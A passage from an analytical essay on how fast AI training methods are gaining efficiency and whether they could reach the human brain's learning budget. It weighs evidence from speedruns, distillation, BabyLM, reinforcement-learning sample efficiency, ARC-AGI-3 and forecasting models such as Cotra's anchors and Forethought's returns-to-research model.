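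Filtering may also matter less at the frontier. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, but a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality than with many passes through a small, clean collection. And some improvements to models matter because they make large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment with small runs can't measure. On the other hand, the experiment used only public collections, most of them selected from the same archive of web pages, so it leaves out expert-written and synthetic data, the kinds Millidge emphasises most.

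Another approach is to keep the data fixed. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach, the reconstruction's lead author, examined the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Contestants all use the same text and the same eight graphics processors. Nearly all the time they saved came from using fewer FLOP. Gundlach estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026.

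The competition began in 2024, so this yearly figure depends on treating its starting point, a copy of a GPT-2 design, as typical of 2019. Contestants also tune their methods to this one task, and the competition's founder doubts that all the methods would work in larger models. Still, Hernandez and Brown found a similar rate, about 1.7-fold a year, when they retrained image classifiers on fixed data.

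Gundlach is less convinced than Millidge that the data itself improved so much. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched the largest GPT-2 on a sentence-completion test with fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational text. GPT-2 probably processed about 100 billion, but it was trained on the same text many times, so part of the reduction came from not repeating text. Gundlach suspects that better quality, with the amount of text held fixed, accounted for a factor of 2 to 4. He is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

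### Nanochat and the cost of matching GPT-2

Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning methods since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data, have reduced training compute by a factor of perhaps 10. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5 for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for changes they did not test. The combined gain is about 30 percent a year. He treats methods that let models handle longer texts separately and does not try to quantify them.

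He checks this against nanochat, a program Karpathy wrote for training small language models. In a post quoted by Simon Willison (2026), Karpathy estimates that OpenAI's GPT-2 run of 2019 took seven days and cost about $43,000. Nanochat exceeded its score on a set of 22 evaluations after about three hours of training, at a cost of $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of 600 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes suggests how the factor might break down:

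| Source of the saving | Factor | Reduces the number of FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | No |
| Better learning methods | 5 | Yes |
| Optimisation, or running the same calculation faster on the chips | 2.5 | No |
| Better data | 8 | Yes |

The four factors multiply to 600 because Byrnes chose them to. He says that the split "might be" right and that he did not check it in detail, and he has no experience training language models. He gives data a large share because GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat was trained on carefully selected educational text, and the evaluations test reasoning and knowledge.

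Other numbers would also fit. Gundlach estimates that hardware became about 10 times cheaper per operation between 2019 and 2024. If that figure is right, everything else together contributed a factor of 60, not 100. A commenter on Byrnes's article objected to the larger estimate for optimisation in an earlier version. Large training runs used about 30 percent of their chips' capacity in 2019 and 38 to 55 percent in later years, an improvement of less than twofold. The commenter also listed 15 newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and Byrnes raised his estimate for learning methods in the revised version.

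Another reader argued that the estimate should also include post-training, because a small model with post-training can match a larger one without it. This is a strong objection to using 30 percent a year as the total rate. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought about a 10-fold efficiency gain on science and mathematics tests. Byrnes considers such changes important, but sees them more as new abilities than as efficiency gains.

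The same reader would count synthetic data as an algorithmic gain, since better algorithms produce it. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go entirely from games it played against itself, and few people would call that better data. For a comparison with people, it makes sense to ask whether the compute used to generate the data was part of the system's own training, as it was for AlphaGo Zero. If so, the system has become better at learning, whereas the gain from data supplied by a larger model comes from better teaching.

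### What the slower rates imply

In Byrnes's split, only learning methods and data reduce the number of operations. Together they contribute a factor of 40 in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. The next table shows how long it would take to close a gap of four orders of magnitude at these rates.

| What the rate includes | Reduction per year | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipes only, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.24× | 43 |
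| Core learning methods since 2018, by Byrnes's estimate | 1.3× | 35 |
| Recipes and data together, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57× | 20 |
| Methods with fixed data, in the NanoGPT speedrun | 1.6× | 20 |
| Methods and data, in the nanochat split | 1.7× | 17 |
| NanoGPT speedrun with a rough allowance for better data | 2.2× | 12 |

At 30 percent a year, parity with the brain's learning efficiency is about 35 years away, compared with about nine at the usual rate for pre-training. The longer figure is a poor forecast of when training will take little compute, because it assumes that data and post-training contribute nothing and that nobody finds another method as important as the Transformer. It is more useful as a warning that, if the learning algorithm itself has improved this slowly, most of the faster progress must come from sources that may not make machines learn more like people.

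All the rates in the table also come from small models or from matching GPT-2. The compute needed to match GPT-4 fell about fivefold a year, in a comparison that included post-training and a model that learned from larger ones.

### The teacher's compute

Distillation can make a model look like a far more efficient learner than it is. Suppose a teacher takes 10^25 FLOP to train, and a student reaches nearly the same performance with 3 percent of that, as DistilBERT did. The student's run takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than the human lifetime budget, but the two runs together take slightly more than 10^25 FLOP, about ten times that budget.

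In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured when distillation is more efficient than ordinary training. They trained teacher and student models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the student's loss. If a developer needs only one student and has no teacher yet, ordinary training is the better use of compute. Distillation is more efficient when the teacher already exists or will have other uses, but only up to a certain amount of compute, which is larger for larger students. With enough data or compute, ordinary training does at least as well. A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student, because the student can't imitate it well.

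In the earlier example, if 100 students shared the teacher, each student's share of the total would be 4 × 10^23 FLOP, 25 times less than training each of them to the teacher's level from scratch. So distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce capable models, but it does not explain how the first one could learn with less compute.

Ho also argues that if developers have never used more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets them reproduce their best model with less compute but does not let them train a better one with 10^25 FLOP. In the parity forecast, a developer with a system trained on 10^28 FLOP might distil it into a student that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. On paper, that would close one and a half of the four orders of magnitude almost at once, without improving how either model learns.

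The continuing fall in prices may have the same cause. Byrnes credits distillation with most of the roughly threefold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of fixed quality. A commenter replied that inventing distillation should give a single jump, after which small models would improve only as fast as large ones. But improvement at that rate is enough to keep prices falling. If a better teacher lets a student with 40 billion parameters match an older student with 100 billion, the price of that quality falls even though the distillation method is the same. The trend then depends on someone continuing to train better teachers.

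Published compute figures often leave out the compute used to prepare training data. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when legislators drafted the European Union's AI Act. Developers now also use significant amounts of compute for distillation, synthetic data and reasoning. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting teacher models and data preparation, but not openly available resources.

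### People have teachers too

The human budget of 10^24 FLOP also leaves out the work of teachers. A student who learns calculus in a year benefits from centuries of work by mathematicians. If forecasters leave that work out of the human budget, it seems unfair to include a teacher model's compute in the machine's.

This reply holds for published human writing. People and language models both learn from books that others wrote, and neither budget includes the work done by the writers' brains. The reply also holds reasonably well for a teacher model with many students, since a schoolteacher's education also benefits hundreds of pupils.

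It fails when the teacher's compute is large compared with the student's and few students share it. If a person had 15,000 hours of lessons with a private tutor, the tutor's brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s, would perform about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which would add only 5 percent to the pupil's budget. By contrast, BERT's training took more than 30 times as much compute as DistilBERT's. A distilled model can also get much more instruction than a person. In the largest of Busbridge and colleagues' runs, the student model learned from a teacher's predictions on 512 billion tokens, equivalent to about 170 lifetimes of reading by Cotra's conversion.

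People can also learn things that nobody has yet explained well. Forethought observes that today's models master a concept such as the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code rather than from the paper that introduced it. When AI systems invent new techniques, no such material will exist at first. They could write it themselves, but the compute used to write it would count toward the compute needed for learning.

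The supply of human expertise also limits how long data can keep improving in the same way. Filtering removes text that is far worse than the best human work, and hiring experts adds text that is close to it. Beyond that level, AI systems would have to create better examples than any person has produced. Forethought expects this to be harder but not impossible, since models can already find better solutions by practising on problems with checkable answers. It adds that reaching this limit probably has only a small effect if progress has not slowed in fields where the data is already close to the best human work.

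The parity forecast is about matching an educated adult's abilities, so training data needn't be better than the best human work. But filtering can save only the compute wasted on bad text, so it does little for a model that already learns from excellent material. If that model still needs more compute than a person with equally good books and teachers, a better learning algorithm has to make up most of the difference.

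## Progress in learning from fewer examples

The halving times measure only compute, although a better learning algorithm should need less data too. Qwen3-30B-A3B matched GPT-4 with about a thirtieth of the compute, but it trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as GPT-3. Forecasters therefore have to track data separately from compute.

Developers had little reason to train models on less text while the web supplied plenty, but that is changing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold each year.

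### The words a child hears

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on small amounts of text, assumes that a child encounters about 100 million words by age 13. An essay on the forum LessWrong, written partly in reply to Byrnes, compares this figure with recordings of children under four, who hear a few million words from adults each year. At that rate a twelve-year-old would have heard tens of millions, so 100 million is a high estimate.

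Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 110,000 to 300,000 times the child's supply of words. The essay describes the gap as roughly four orders of magnitude, but its own figures imply more than five. Adults also read, and Cotra's conversion puts a lifetime of reading at about 3 billion tokens. Qwen3 was trained on 12,000 times that amount.

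Counting words leaves out everything a child sees, hears and touches. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes had delivered over 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second per fibre and 16,000 waking hours. The essay revises this estimate because measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 bits a second per fibre instead of 80, the two eyes see nearly the same scene, and text collections have grown. By its estimate, a twelve-year-old has received about 15 times as much visual information as a large text collection contains.

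Byrnes answers that people who are blind from birth are just as intelligent and competent as sighted people, except at tasks that need sight. He thinks vision supplies more than 99 percent of the data that reaches the brain, though he did not check the figure. If he is right, a blind child receives only about a seventh as much information as the text collection contains, by the essay's own method of counting. A large volume of visual data therefore cannot be the main reason people need so few words. Byrnes adds that leading models also train on images, which the comparison leaves out.

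Children's ability to act on the world may matter more than how many words they hear. A child can ask a question, drop a cup to see what happens, and get an immediate response to a mistake, while a model in pre-training receives text that people wrote for other purposes. Nobody has a good way to convert this advantage into a number of words, so the gap of five orders of magnitude applies only to words, not to experience as a whole.

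### Training on a child's supply of text

BabyLM entrants may train on 100 million words in the main text track and 10 million in a smaller one. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) reports that the winning design in the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar and basic language understanding, which need little knowledge of the world. Many entrants tried presenting easy text before hard text, with little success.

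*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu et al., 2024) reported a strong relationship between the compute an entry used and its average score. The rules limited the amount of text but not how many times a model could train on it, so some of the progress came from using more compute on the same words. For the 2025 round, the organisers allowed at most ten passes through the data.

Kim and colleagues tested this use of compute directly. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. With standard methods, making the model larger or repeating the text more often eventually caused overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Much stronger weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, prevented this. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual strength.

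They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. An ensemble of five models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, reached a loss that the standard method would have needed 3.75 times as much text to reach. Kim and colleagues estimate that infinitely many, infinitely large models would raise this factor to 5.17. The larger figure is usually quoted, but it depends on extending one fitted curve to the limit and then fitting a second curve to the results. The estimated advantage was about the same with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

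In a separate test, the researchers continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored slightly higher than one model trained on 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. However, the single model used an earlier study's settings. Changing only the batch size (the amount of text processed between updates to the model) had raised the score of a model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. Some of the 17.5-fold gain therefore probably comes from poor settings for the single model.

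By 2026 this approach had its own competition, *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a counterpart to the speedrun that Gundlach examined. Contestants get 100 million tokens and as much compute as they want, and the lowest loss wins. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model under these conditions. They saved copies at many points in training, and trained each copy partly to imitate the one before. They then combined the copies' predictions, giving more weight to copies that corrected one another's errors.

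After a total of 256 passes through the text, the method was about 12 times as data-efficient as nanochat, compared with about 10 times for an ordinary ensemble. After 960 passes, nearly four times as much training, it was 12.9 times as efficient, a gain of only about 8 percent.

One hundred million tokens is about 75 million words, so this model learned from less text than the BabyLM child hears. By the usual approximation, its 960 passes over the text took at least 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the human lifetime budget. By these estimates, the model stayed within the human budgets for both text and compute. But it answered only 49 percent of a set of easy school science questions correctly, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. A 12.9-fold gain in data efficiency makes 100 million tokens worth about 1.3 billion, and Qwen3 was trained on 28,000 times that many.

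Models can also write more text to learn from. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rephrase each of 164,000 web documents 32 times. Training on the original and rephrased text together cut the amount of original text needed by a factor of 1.48. The factor rose to 1.80 when the researchers instead had the language model write explanations linking each part of a document to the next and inserted them into the document.

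Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote this material, had been trained on trillions of tokens, so the student had indirect access to far more than 200 million. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect the method to work with a writer model trained on the same text as the student. An experiment by Yang and colleagues (2025), described in the reply to Byrnes, gives some support for this. They trained the writer on the student's own text collection, and its output gave the student up to about 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. However, they also used an outside model to help find related documents.

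### Saving data by spending compute

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work showing that training on the same text up to four times works nearly as well as training on the same total number of tokens of fresh text. A developer can therefore use a quarter as much text for the same compute with little loss. Further passes soon bring much smaller gains, so reducing the text further requires larger models or ensembles.

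The Chinchilla scaling law gives an idea of the price of a larger model. A developer who enlarges the model reduces the law's error term for model size, so the term for data can rise without increasing the total. Suppose that both terms start out equal and that both exponents are 0.37, close to the fitted values. Using s times less data multiplies the data term by s^0.37, so the model must grow by a factor of

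(2 − s^0.37)^(−1/0.37)

to keep the same error. Training compute changes by this factor divided by s.

| Reduction in data | Growth in model size | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.5× | 1.3× |
| 4× | 20× | 5× |
| 5× | 94× | 19× |
| 6× | about 2,000× | about 340× |
| 6.5× | unlimited | unlimited |

Halving the data requires about 30 percent more compute, but the compute needed soon becomes impractically large with further cuts. At a reduction of about 6.5-fold, the data term alone equals the total permitted error, so no increase in model size can make up for the missing data. If this law applied to brains, their size could explain only a small part of a gap of five orders of magnitude.

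Ensembles get around this limit to some extent, but they have a limit of their own. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, fitted a law in which M models reduce the loss by

G × (1 − 1/M)^μ

where G is the largest reduction that ensembling can bring and μ should be close to 1. If μ is exactly 1, two models give half of that reduction, ten give 90 percent, and a hundred give 99 percent.

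They tested the law on 100 million tokens. An earlier method reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 FLOP and got worse with more compute. Their method adjusts weight decay and other settings to the size of the run and the number of passes, and adds ensemble members as compute grows. It reached 3.27 at 10^19 FLOP and just under 3.20 at 10^20. It therefore lowered the loss by 0.08 at equal compute, but a further reduction of about 0.07 required ten times as much compute.

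Their rule of thumb is that a second ensemble member becomes worthwhile at about 1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of different tokens available. For 100 million tokens, the threshold is about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. For 10 trillion tokens, it would be 7 × 10^28 FLOP, which is more than the largest known training runs have used. The 10-trillion-token figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments, but it suggests why developers with trillions of tokens have had no use for ensembles.

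The rule also implies that current methods would gain almost nothing from more compute long before they reached the amount a human brain uses. For 100 million tokens and 10^24 FLOP, the rule gives an ensemble of about 13,000 models, nearly all of which would add almost nothing to performance. Baron and colleagues expect researchers to find other ways to turn compute into better performance on fixed data.

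Better methods can also reduce the compute needed. Mandal and colleagues needed only about 56 passes to match an ordinary ensemble that used 256. Occasionally a method saves both data and compute. The reply to Byrnes describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), who first trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns that simple random rules had generated on a grid. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. The patterns contain no facts about the world, so the model probably learns from them how to work out a rule from examples.

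The essay nevertheless predicts that most future savings in data will require more compute, because developers will first adopt the methods that save both. A system could then approach human levels of data use while moving further from human levels of compute use, which would count as a step backwards in a forecast of compute parity. For example, a developer might cut the data for a 10^25 FLOP training run by a factor of five by using the much larger model in the table. The run would then take nearly 2 × 10^26 FLOP, equivalent to the compute of almost 200 human lifetimes of learning instead of ten.

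### Two hours of Atari

Researchers have measured data efficiency for longer in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, and each step it takes is one sample. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) used published training curves to compare how many samples different algorithms needed to reach the same score. Efficiency had doubled every 10 to 18 months on Atari games. In tasks where a simulated body must learn to move, efficiency had doubled every 5 to 24 months when the system received exact positions and every 4 to 9 months when it received only images.

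Progress on Atari then continued at least as fast. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye et al., 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which nearly matched the scores of DeepMind's 2015 DQN system with a five-hundredth of the play. Sample efficiency therefore doubled about nine times in under seven years, or about once every nine months. EfficientZero needed two hours of play per game, about as long as the human testers in the standard comparison had practised.

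Its 2024 successor, EfficientZero V2, raised the average score after two hours to 2.43 times the human level, according to the reply to Byrnes. A few games with very high scores pull this average up, and the median was 1.29. The system beat the human score on 15 of 26 games. It did best in fast games that reward nearly every good move. In *Private Eye*, where a player must search for a long time before earning much, it scored 100 points and the human scored about 70,000.

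These systems need less play because they do more computation for each step. EfficientZero V2 learns to predict what its actions will lead to, tries out possible moves in that internal model before choosing one, and later reanalyses old games with its improved model. DeepMind's Dreamer 4 went further and practised only inside its own simulation. It learned to find diamonds in the game *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play. Earlier systems that learned from recordings had used 100 times as much data and did worse.

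Whether imagined play should count as experience depends on the question. A robotics company cares about how long a real robot must run, so practice in simulation hardly counts. Byrnes objects to leaving imagined play out of a comparison with people. If a system needs 100 real games and 40 million imagined ones to learn chess, he considers the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. A person who replays a game mentally stops paying attention to the world, so imagination takes up some of a lifetime's hours. Imagined games clearly count toward the compute budget, because they use FLOP just as real ones do.

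### Learning a new task without retraining

The experiments described so far concern training, which changes a system's parameters. A trained model can also adapt during a task, with its parameters fixed, by using what it has already seen in that task. For example, a language model can read the documentation for unfamiliar software once and then use the software correctly. A person who learns a new game in ten minutes does something comparable, but may also remember the game a year later.

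ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this ability. The games come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them.

ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions in its human baseline by the number the system took and squaring the result. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Extra credit for beating the baseline is limited, and an unfinished level scores nothing. A low score can therefore mean either that a system finished few levels or that it finished them all but took far more actions than the baseline.

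When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50 percent, according to the revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. A system that finished every level with about 26 percent more actions than the baseline would also score 62.7 percent. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, which uses OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view. The Standard score is the better one to compare with earlier models, and the gap between the two scores shows how much the result depends on managing the record of past moves.

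In six months, leading models went from hardly being able to learn new games from few actions to doing it fairly well. This is strong evidence against the claim that such models cannot adapt quickly to an unfamiliar task. It is weak evidence about the human budgets, because the score doesn't count the text and compute used to train the model or the computation it performs between moves. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. Each game is short, so the result is also weak evidence about whether a model could get better at a job over a year.

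### How much of the gap is prior knowledge

People come to a new game expecting objects to fall, ladders to be for climbing and keys to open doors, while many game-playing systems begin with random parameters. According to the reply to Byrnes, such comparisons create much of the apparent gap in learning efficiency. For example, a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has spent nearly two decades learning how objects and people move.

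Dubey and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much this knowledge helps. They altered a simple platform game so that players could no longer rely on it, for example by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks, hiding which surfaces a player could stand on, or rotating the picture so that gravity seemed to pull sideways. People finished the original in less than two minutes. When the researchers hid the main visual clues about objects all at once, people needed more than twenty minutes, and many explored almost at random. Most of these changes had little effect on a reinforcement-learning system playing a smaller version of the game, since it had never used the clues.

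So prior knowledge made people at least ten times as fast in this game. But they still finished the altered version in about twenty minutes. The experiment cannot measure how long a person without any prior knowledge would take, because even in the hardest version players could still use their sense of space and their understanding of cause and effect.

Researchers have also tried the opposite, giving a machine some of this knowledge. Tsividis and colleagues (2021) built a system with general concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned Atari-like games with nearly as little play as people need. This shows that the knowledge is valuable, at least in games that fit these concepts. Byrnes points out that the system did not use deep learning, so its success does not show that a neural network with the same knowledge would learn as fast.

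Prior knowledge explains much less of the gap in lifetime budgets than of the gap in learning single games. People learn most of what they know about ladders, keys and traffic after birth, and the human budgets of 100 million words and 10^24 FLOP already include childhood. They leave out only what people inherit through evolution. It is therefore fair to compare a driving lesson with further training of a model that already knows a great deal, and a whole childhood with a whole training run.

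Byrnes makes a similar point about driving. If prior experience fully explained how quickly people learn to drive, a company could let a general learning algorithm spend the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then teach it to drive in thirty hours. He says no existing algorithm could do this, or someone would have used it instead of collecting billions of miles of driving. The essay's author replies that there is about a 60 percent chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 would learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. The author attributes part of the difficulty to having to fit the finished model in a car's computer. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at low precision.

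Nobody has run either experiment. Language models provide a partial test, since they begin a new task with more factual knowledge than any person has. In March 2026 they scored less than 1 percent on games that people could solve, so factual knowledge alone was not enough. Their rapid improvement since then suggests that developers could supply much of what was missing without a wholly new kind of network. The results provide no evidence that developers also reduced the amount of text or compute needed to train a model.

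## Whether progress stops before or near the brain's efficiency

If required compute keeps falling 6-fold a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude closes in a little over five years. But if methods can never become more than a thousand times as efficient as they are now, the gap never closes. If someone finds a method two years from now that cuts required compute a hundredfold, the gap closes about seven months after that.

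Steady past progress is compatible with all three futures. Each method could reach its own limit just as researchers find the next one, and total progress would still look like a straight line on a logarithmic graph until researchers failed to find another.

### Limits in forecasting models

Cotra set a limit on algorithmic progress for each of her six estimates of the compute a transformative model needs. Three of the estimates scale up existing neural networks and differ in horizon, which is how long a model must act before it can learn whether it did well. Another, the genome anchor, assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

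| Estimate | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Halving time | Largest reduction allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, horizon up to 32 years | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
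| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

She allowed larger reductions for harder problems because she assumed they leave more room for better methods. For the lifetime anchor, the limit is 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the human budget. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* points out that her probability curves level off late in the century mainly because of assumptions like these. In her model, algorithmic progress stops after about 45 years and computation stops getting cheaper after about 50, so only economic growth contributes after that.

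Cotra's two smallest limits already look too low. By Epoch AI's figures, methods became 243 times as efficient from 2020 to 2025, which is more than either limit allows for the whole century. Her limits apply to training a transformative model, though, while the measurements apply to tests that existing models can pass. A limit of 100-fold could still be right, but only if much of the measured gain doesn't carry over to a transformative model.

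Epoch AI included a limit in its own forecast of 2023, the Direct Approach. The forecast uses a scaling law to estimate how much training a model needs before human judges struggle to distinguish its scientific writing from an expert's. It then projects when developers will have that much effective compute. The efficiency gain A follows the formula

A = L × (1 − e^(−v/L))

where v is the gain if the past trend continued and L is the largest gain possible. When v is a tenth of L, A is still 95 percent of v. When v equals L, A is 63 percent of L. Nearly all the slowdown therefore happens within the last order of magnitude before the limit, and a forecaster who watched the trend would get almost no warning of it.

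Because the trend gives so little information about L, Epoch AI's researchers chose its range in an internal poll. Their distribution has a median of about five orders of magnitude of improvement over 2023 methods, with an 80 percent range of roughly 2 to 12. It implies about a one-in-three chance that methods never become 10,000 times as efficient as they were in 2023. The thirtyfold saving in matching GPT-4 already accounts for one and a half of those orders of magnitude.

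### Falling returns to research

Forethought assumes a more gradual slowdown, in which improvements get harder to find all the way to the limit. It describes this difficulty with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* had earlier used a simple economic model to examine whether progress would speed up once AI systems did the research. In this kind of model, better software also means more research labour, so each doubling of software takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

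The best data come from image classifiers, for which r was about 1.4. Forethought doubles this figure because more efficient training also produces more capable models. It then raises the result to 4 to include gains after pre-training, and lowers it to 3 because it assumes that compute for experiments stops growing. Finally, it lowers r to 1.7, reasoning that growing hardware let past researchers try methods at unexplored scales. Several of these steps are guesses, and Forethought's final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6.

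Forethought supposes that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its effective limit, and that r falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude of progress, reaching zero at the limit. Since r starts at 1.7, it falls by 0.17 per order of magnitude. About three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030 would reduce it by 0.51, to roughly 1.2, which is Forethought's median for the time when AI systems take over the research.

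From then on, the median distance to the limit is 11 orders of magnitude. With r starting at 1.2, progress speeds up for nearly two orders of magnitude and then begins to slow. Forethought counts each halving of required training compute as two doublings of software. With that conversion and Forethought's other median values, the formula gives about nine months to close a gap of four orders of magnitude, compared with ten months at a constant pace. A limit 11 orders of magnitude away therefore causes no delay.

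The result is very different if the limit lies at the human budget, four orders of magnitude away. By the same formula, the first three orders would take about a year and the next half order about twenty months. Reaching 3.9 would take some thirty years. This case matters because Forethought estimated the distance to the limit for gains in capability at fixed training compute, and thinks there may be much less room to reduce compute at fixed capability.

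Forethought says its assumption about r could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the limit if large gains require experiments that nobody has the compute to run. They might also hold steady until software is within an order of magnitude of the limit.

Falling returns are hard to detect from a measured halving time because research effort has also grown. If the number of researchers rises fast enough, required compute can keep halving at regular intervals even as each researcher achieves less and less. The trend could therefore slow when companies stop hiring, long before methods are near any limit.

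### The brain as an existence proof

The limits in these models come from polls and assumptions, but the brain provides some physical evidence. According to Epoch AI, Cotra treated the brain as a "proof of concept" for the amount of compute that can train a general intelligence. By Carlsmith's estimate, some possible program could therefore learn an educated adult's abilities with about 10^24 FLOP.

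If this is correct, a limit above the human budget can only be a limit on what researchers manage to find, not on what is possible. Cotra's 10^26 FLOP for the lifetime anchor makes sense as a guess about this century's research, but not as a claim about what any learning algorithm could ever do.

The argument depends on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed. If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of his range, it would show only that learning with 10^26 FLOP is possible. Progress could then stop at Cotra's limit and still match the brain's efficiency.

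### Evolution's share of the training

However, evolution shaped a baby's brain over hundreds of millions of years. Cotra estimated that all the animal brains of that period performed about 10^41 FLOP. If that computation counts as training, childhood only fine-tunes the brain, and 10^24 FLOP understates the total by 17 orders of magnitude.

Byrnes replies that the genome is more like the source code of a learning algorithm than like a set of trained parameters. The genome's size supports this view. The human genome contains about 6 × 10^9 bits, and the brain has at least 10^14 synapses. Even if the whole genome described the brain, there would be at most about one bit for every 17,000 synapses. That may be enough to specify kinds of neurons, a general plan of connections, rules for changing them and some instincts, but not the strength of each connection.

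Treating 10^41 FLOP as one long training run is also misleading, because nearly all that computation took place in the brains of individual animals, and most of what they learned was lost when they died. Their descendants inherited genes, which changed only slightly from one generation to the next.

The genome could still hold a lot of knowledge. At two bytes per parameter, its 7.5 × 10^8 bytes could store a neural network with 375 million parameters, more than twice as many as the version of GPT-2 that Josephson's team tested. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, but even a small amount of well-chosen information can greatly reduce the amount of learning needed. Evolution may therefore have supplied useful knowledge as well as a learning method.

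More important for the forecast, developers have to find the method and the inherited knowledge only once, and the compute they use in the search doesn't count toward later training runs. The brain is good evidence that a run of 10^24 FLOP could be enough for a program that includes whatever a newborn inherits, but it provides very little evidence about how hard such a program is to find.

Byrnes's scenario assumes that people can understand the brain's learning algorithm. If the algorithm's parts interact in ways too complicated for anyone to design by hand, developers would have to use an automated search to find an algorithm that works. The search might take far more than 10^24 FLOP and could produce an algorithm quite unlike the brain's.

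### Neurons and chips

The brain's method may also work better on neurons than on chips. A synapse stores its strength where the brain uses it, whereas a chip has to move parameters between memory and processors. Forethought notes that evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together, which developers can't do if they can only improve software on existing chips.

Byrnes thinks chips have the advantage over brains because they are, by his estimate, about ten million times as fast as neurons. A fast processor can imitate a slower, more parallel one by performing its steps in turn, but a slow processor can't imitate a fast one. Developers can therefore use the brain's methods as well as methods that brains can't use.

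Byrnes seems to be right if we count only FLOP, because Carlsmith's estimate already converts the brain's activity into operations on a computer. But a FLOP count leaves out moving data. A system that had to store and update 10^14 parameters might use no more operations than a human brain and still be slow or expensive to train. The existence proof is therefore better evidence that a system could match the brain in compute than that it could do so in time or money.

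### Whether the brain marks a limit

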